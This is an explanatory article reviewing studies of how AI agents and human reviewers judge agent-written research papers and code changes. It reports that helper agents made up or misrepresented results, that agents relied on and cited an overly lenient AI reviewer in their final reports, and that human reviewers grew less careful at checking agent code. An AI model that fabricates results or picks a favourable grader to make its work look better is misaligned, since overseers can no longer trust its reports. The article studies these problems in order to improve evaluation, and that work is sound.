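Over all the papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69, so Codex would send back a paper that Kimi Code would pass as adequate. The reviewers' averages differed by up to 2.8 points, while the average scores of the three authors' papers differed by only about 1.2.

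Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this to general severity, not to agents favouring their own papers, and Kimi Code gave its lowest scores to its own papers. It is less clear whether Codex favoured its own work. It rated its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers preferred Claude Code's by about half a point. However, Codex's papers had the fewest mismatches, so its preference may have been justified.

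The paper also found that an outside AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave scores 0.4 to 0.9 points higher than the three agents, which had the files available. Seeing the files probably exposed some faults, but reviewers also differ in how severely they score, and that alone could produce a gap of this size.

### Good criticism, little repair

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reviews of their own work with expert reviews. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors judged the results. In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use per question. The original authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

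When the agents reviewed their own work, they had found many of the same faults as the experts. On the first paper, about the personas of language models, both the expert and the agent objected that the traits studied were hand-picked. On the second, both objected that a few failed attempts at a detection method don't prove that no method can work. The agents never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but they were more lenient than the experts, mostly giving a "Weak Reject".

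The agents didn't make good use of this criticism. They responded to basic objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but kept the weak data and methods. This made the papers more honest, but it didn't answer the research question. The self-reviews also listed serious faults next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents had used less than half of their model budget when they stopped.

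Both agents also had access to outside AI reviewers. One reviewer was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent that can choose among reviewers can end up relying on the one that makes the most mistakes in its favour.

The study covers only two questions and five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with expert reviews covers only two papers, both bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit something, so a heavily qualified negative result may have been their most honest option.

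Checking worked better when one agent examined another's results. The researchers found five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five before the final draft.

### When human reviewers approve more

Developers often use human approval as the label for whether an agent's work was good. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers' standards for approval stay the same over time. It covers 11,429 reviews of agent-written code changes on GitHub, made during seven months of 2025 by 400 people who reviewed such changes repeatedly. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last.

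The reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents may have written better code. Yu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. The size of the changes stayed about the same, so later ones weren't obviously easier to review. The reviewers whose approval rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient towards everyone.

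Better code would produce much the same pattern, though. Reviewers would approve more of it and have fewer faults to comment on, and their treatment of human-written code wouldn't need to change. All four main agents received updates during 2025. Based on their statistical analysis, the researchers attribute the rise to each reviewer's experience rather than the date, but the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time. The study has no independent measure of code quality, so it can't show whether better code caused the pattern.

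The difference matters a great deal for anyone using approvals as labels. Suppose reviewers at first approve 50% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, and half of all changes are good. They approve 30% overall, and 17% of what they approve is bad. Approval could then rise to 36.8% in either of two ways:

| | Good changes | Bad changes that reviewers approve | Approval rate | Bad changes among approvals |
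|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 10% | 30.0% | 17% |
| Better code | 67% | 10% | 36.8% | 9% |
| Weaker scrutiny | 50% | 23.6% | 36.8% | 32% |

If reviewers become less careful over time, a newer version of an agent can seem better only because it was reviewed later. Any correction for grader errors that relies on the reviewers' labels will also be wrong, and a model trained on their approvals will learn from more bad examples. One safeguard is to occasionally add changes with known verdicts to the review queue, much as METR included already merged human patches in its maintainers' reviews.

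### The missing comparison

Recorded runs include difficulties that can't arise in short experiments, such as those where a model answers a maths question and then reviews its answer. A coding agent can pass every test and still upload its work to the wrong repository, and a research agent can spend days refining a project that it should have abandoned on the first day.

But a recording doesn't show how the same run would have gone without the review. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents revised only work that they had scored poorly, so the papers with the most revisions probably started out worst. Comparing them with papers that passed at once could make revision look harmful even if it helped. Comparing final drafts with first drafts could make self-review look more helpful than it was, because the agent also spent more time and computation on the final drafts. To isolate the effect of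 self-review, researchers would have to switch it off in randomly chosen runs of the same kind of long task, let the agent spend the saved effort on the work itself, and have outsiders grade all the results without knowing which runs included self-review.
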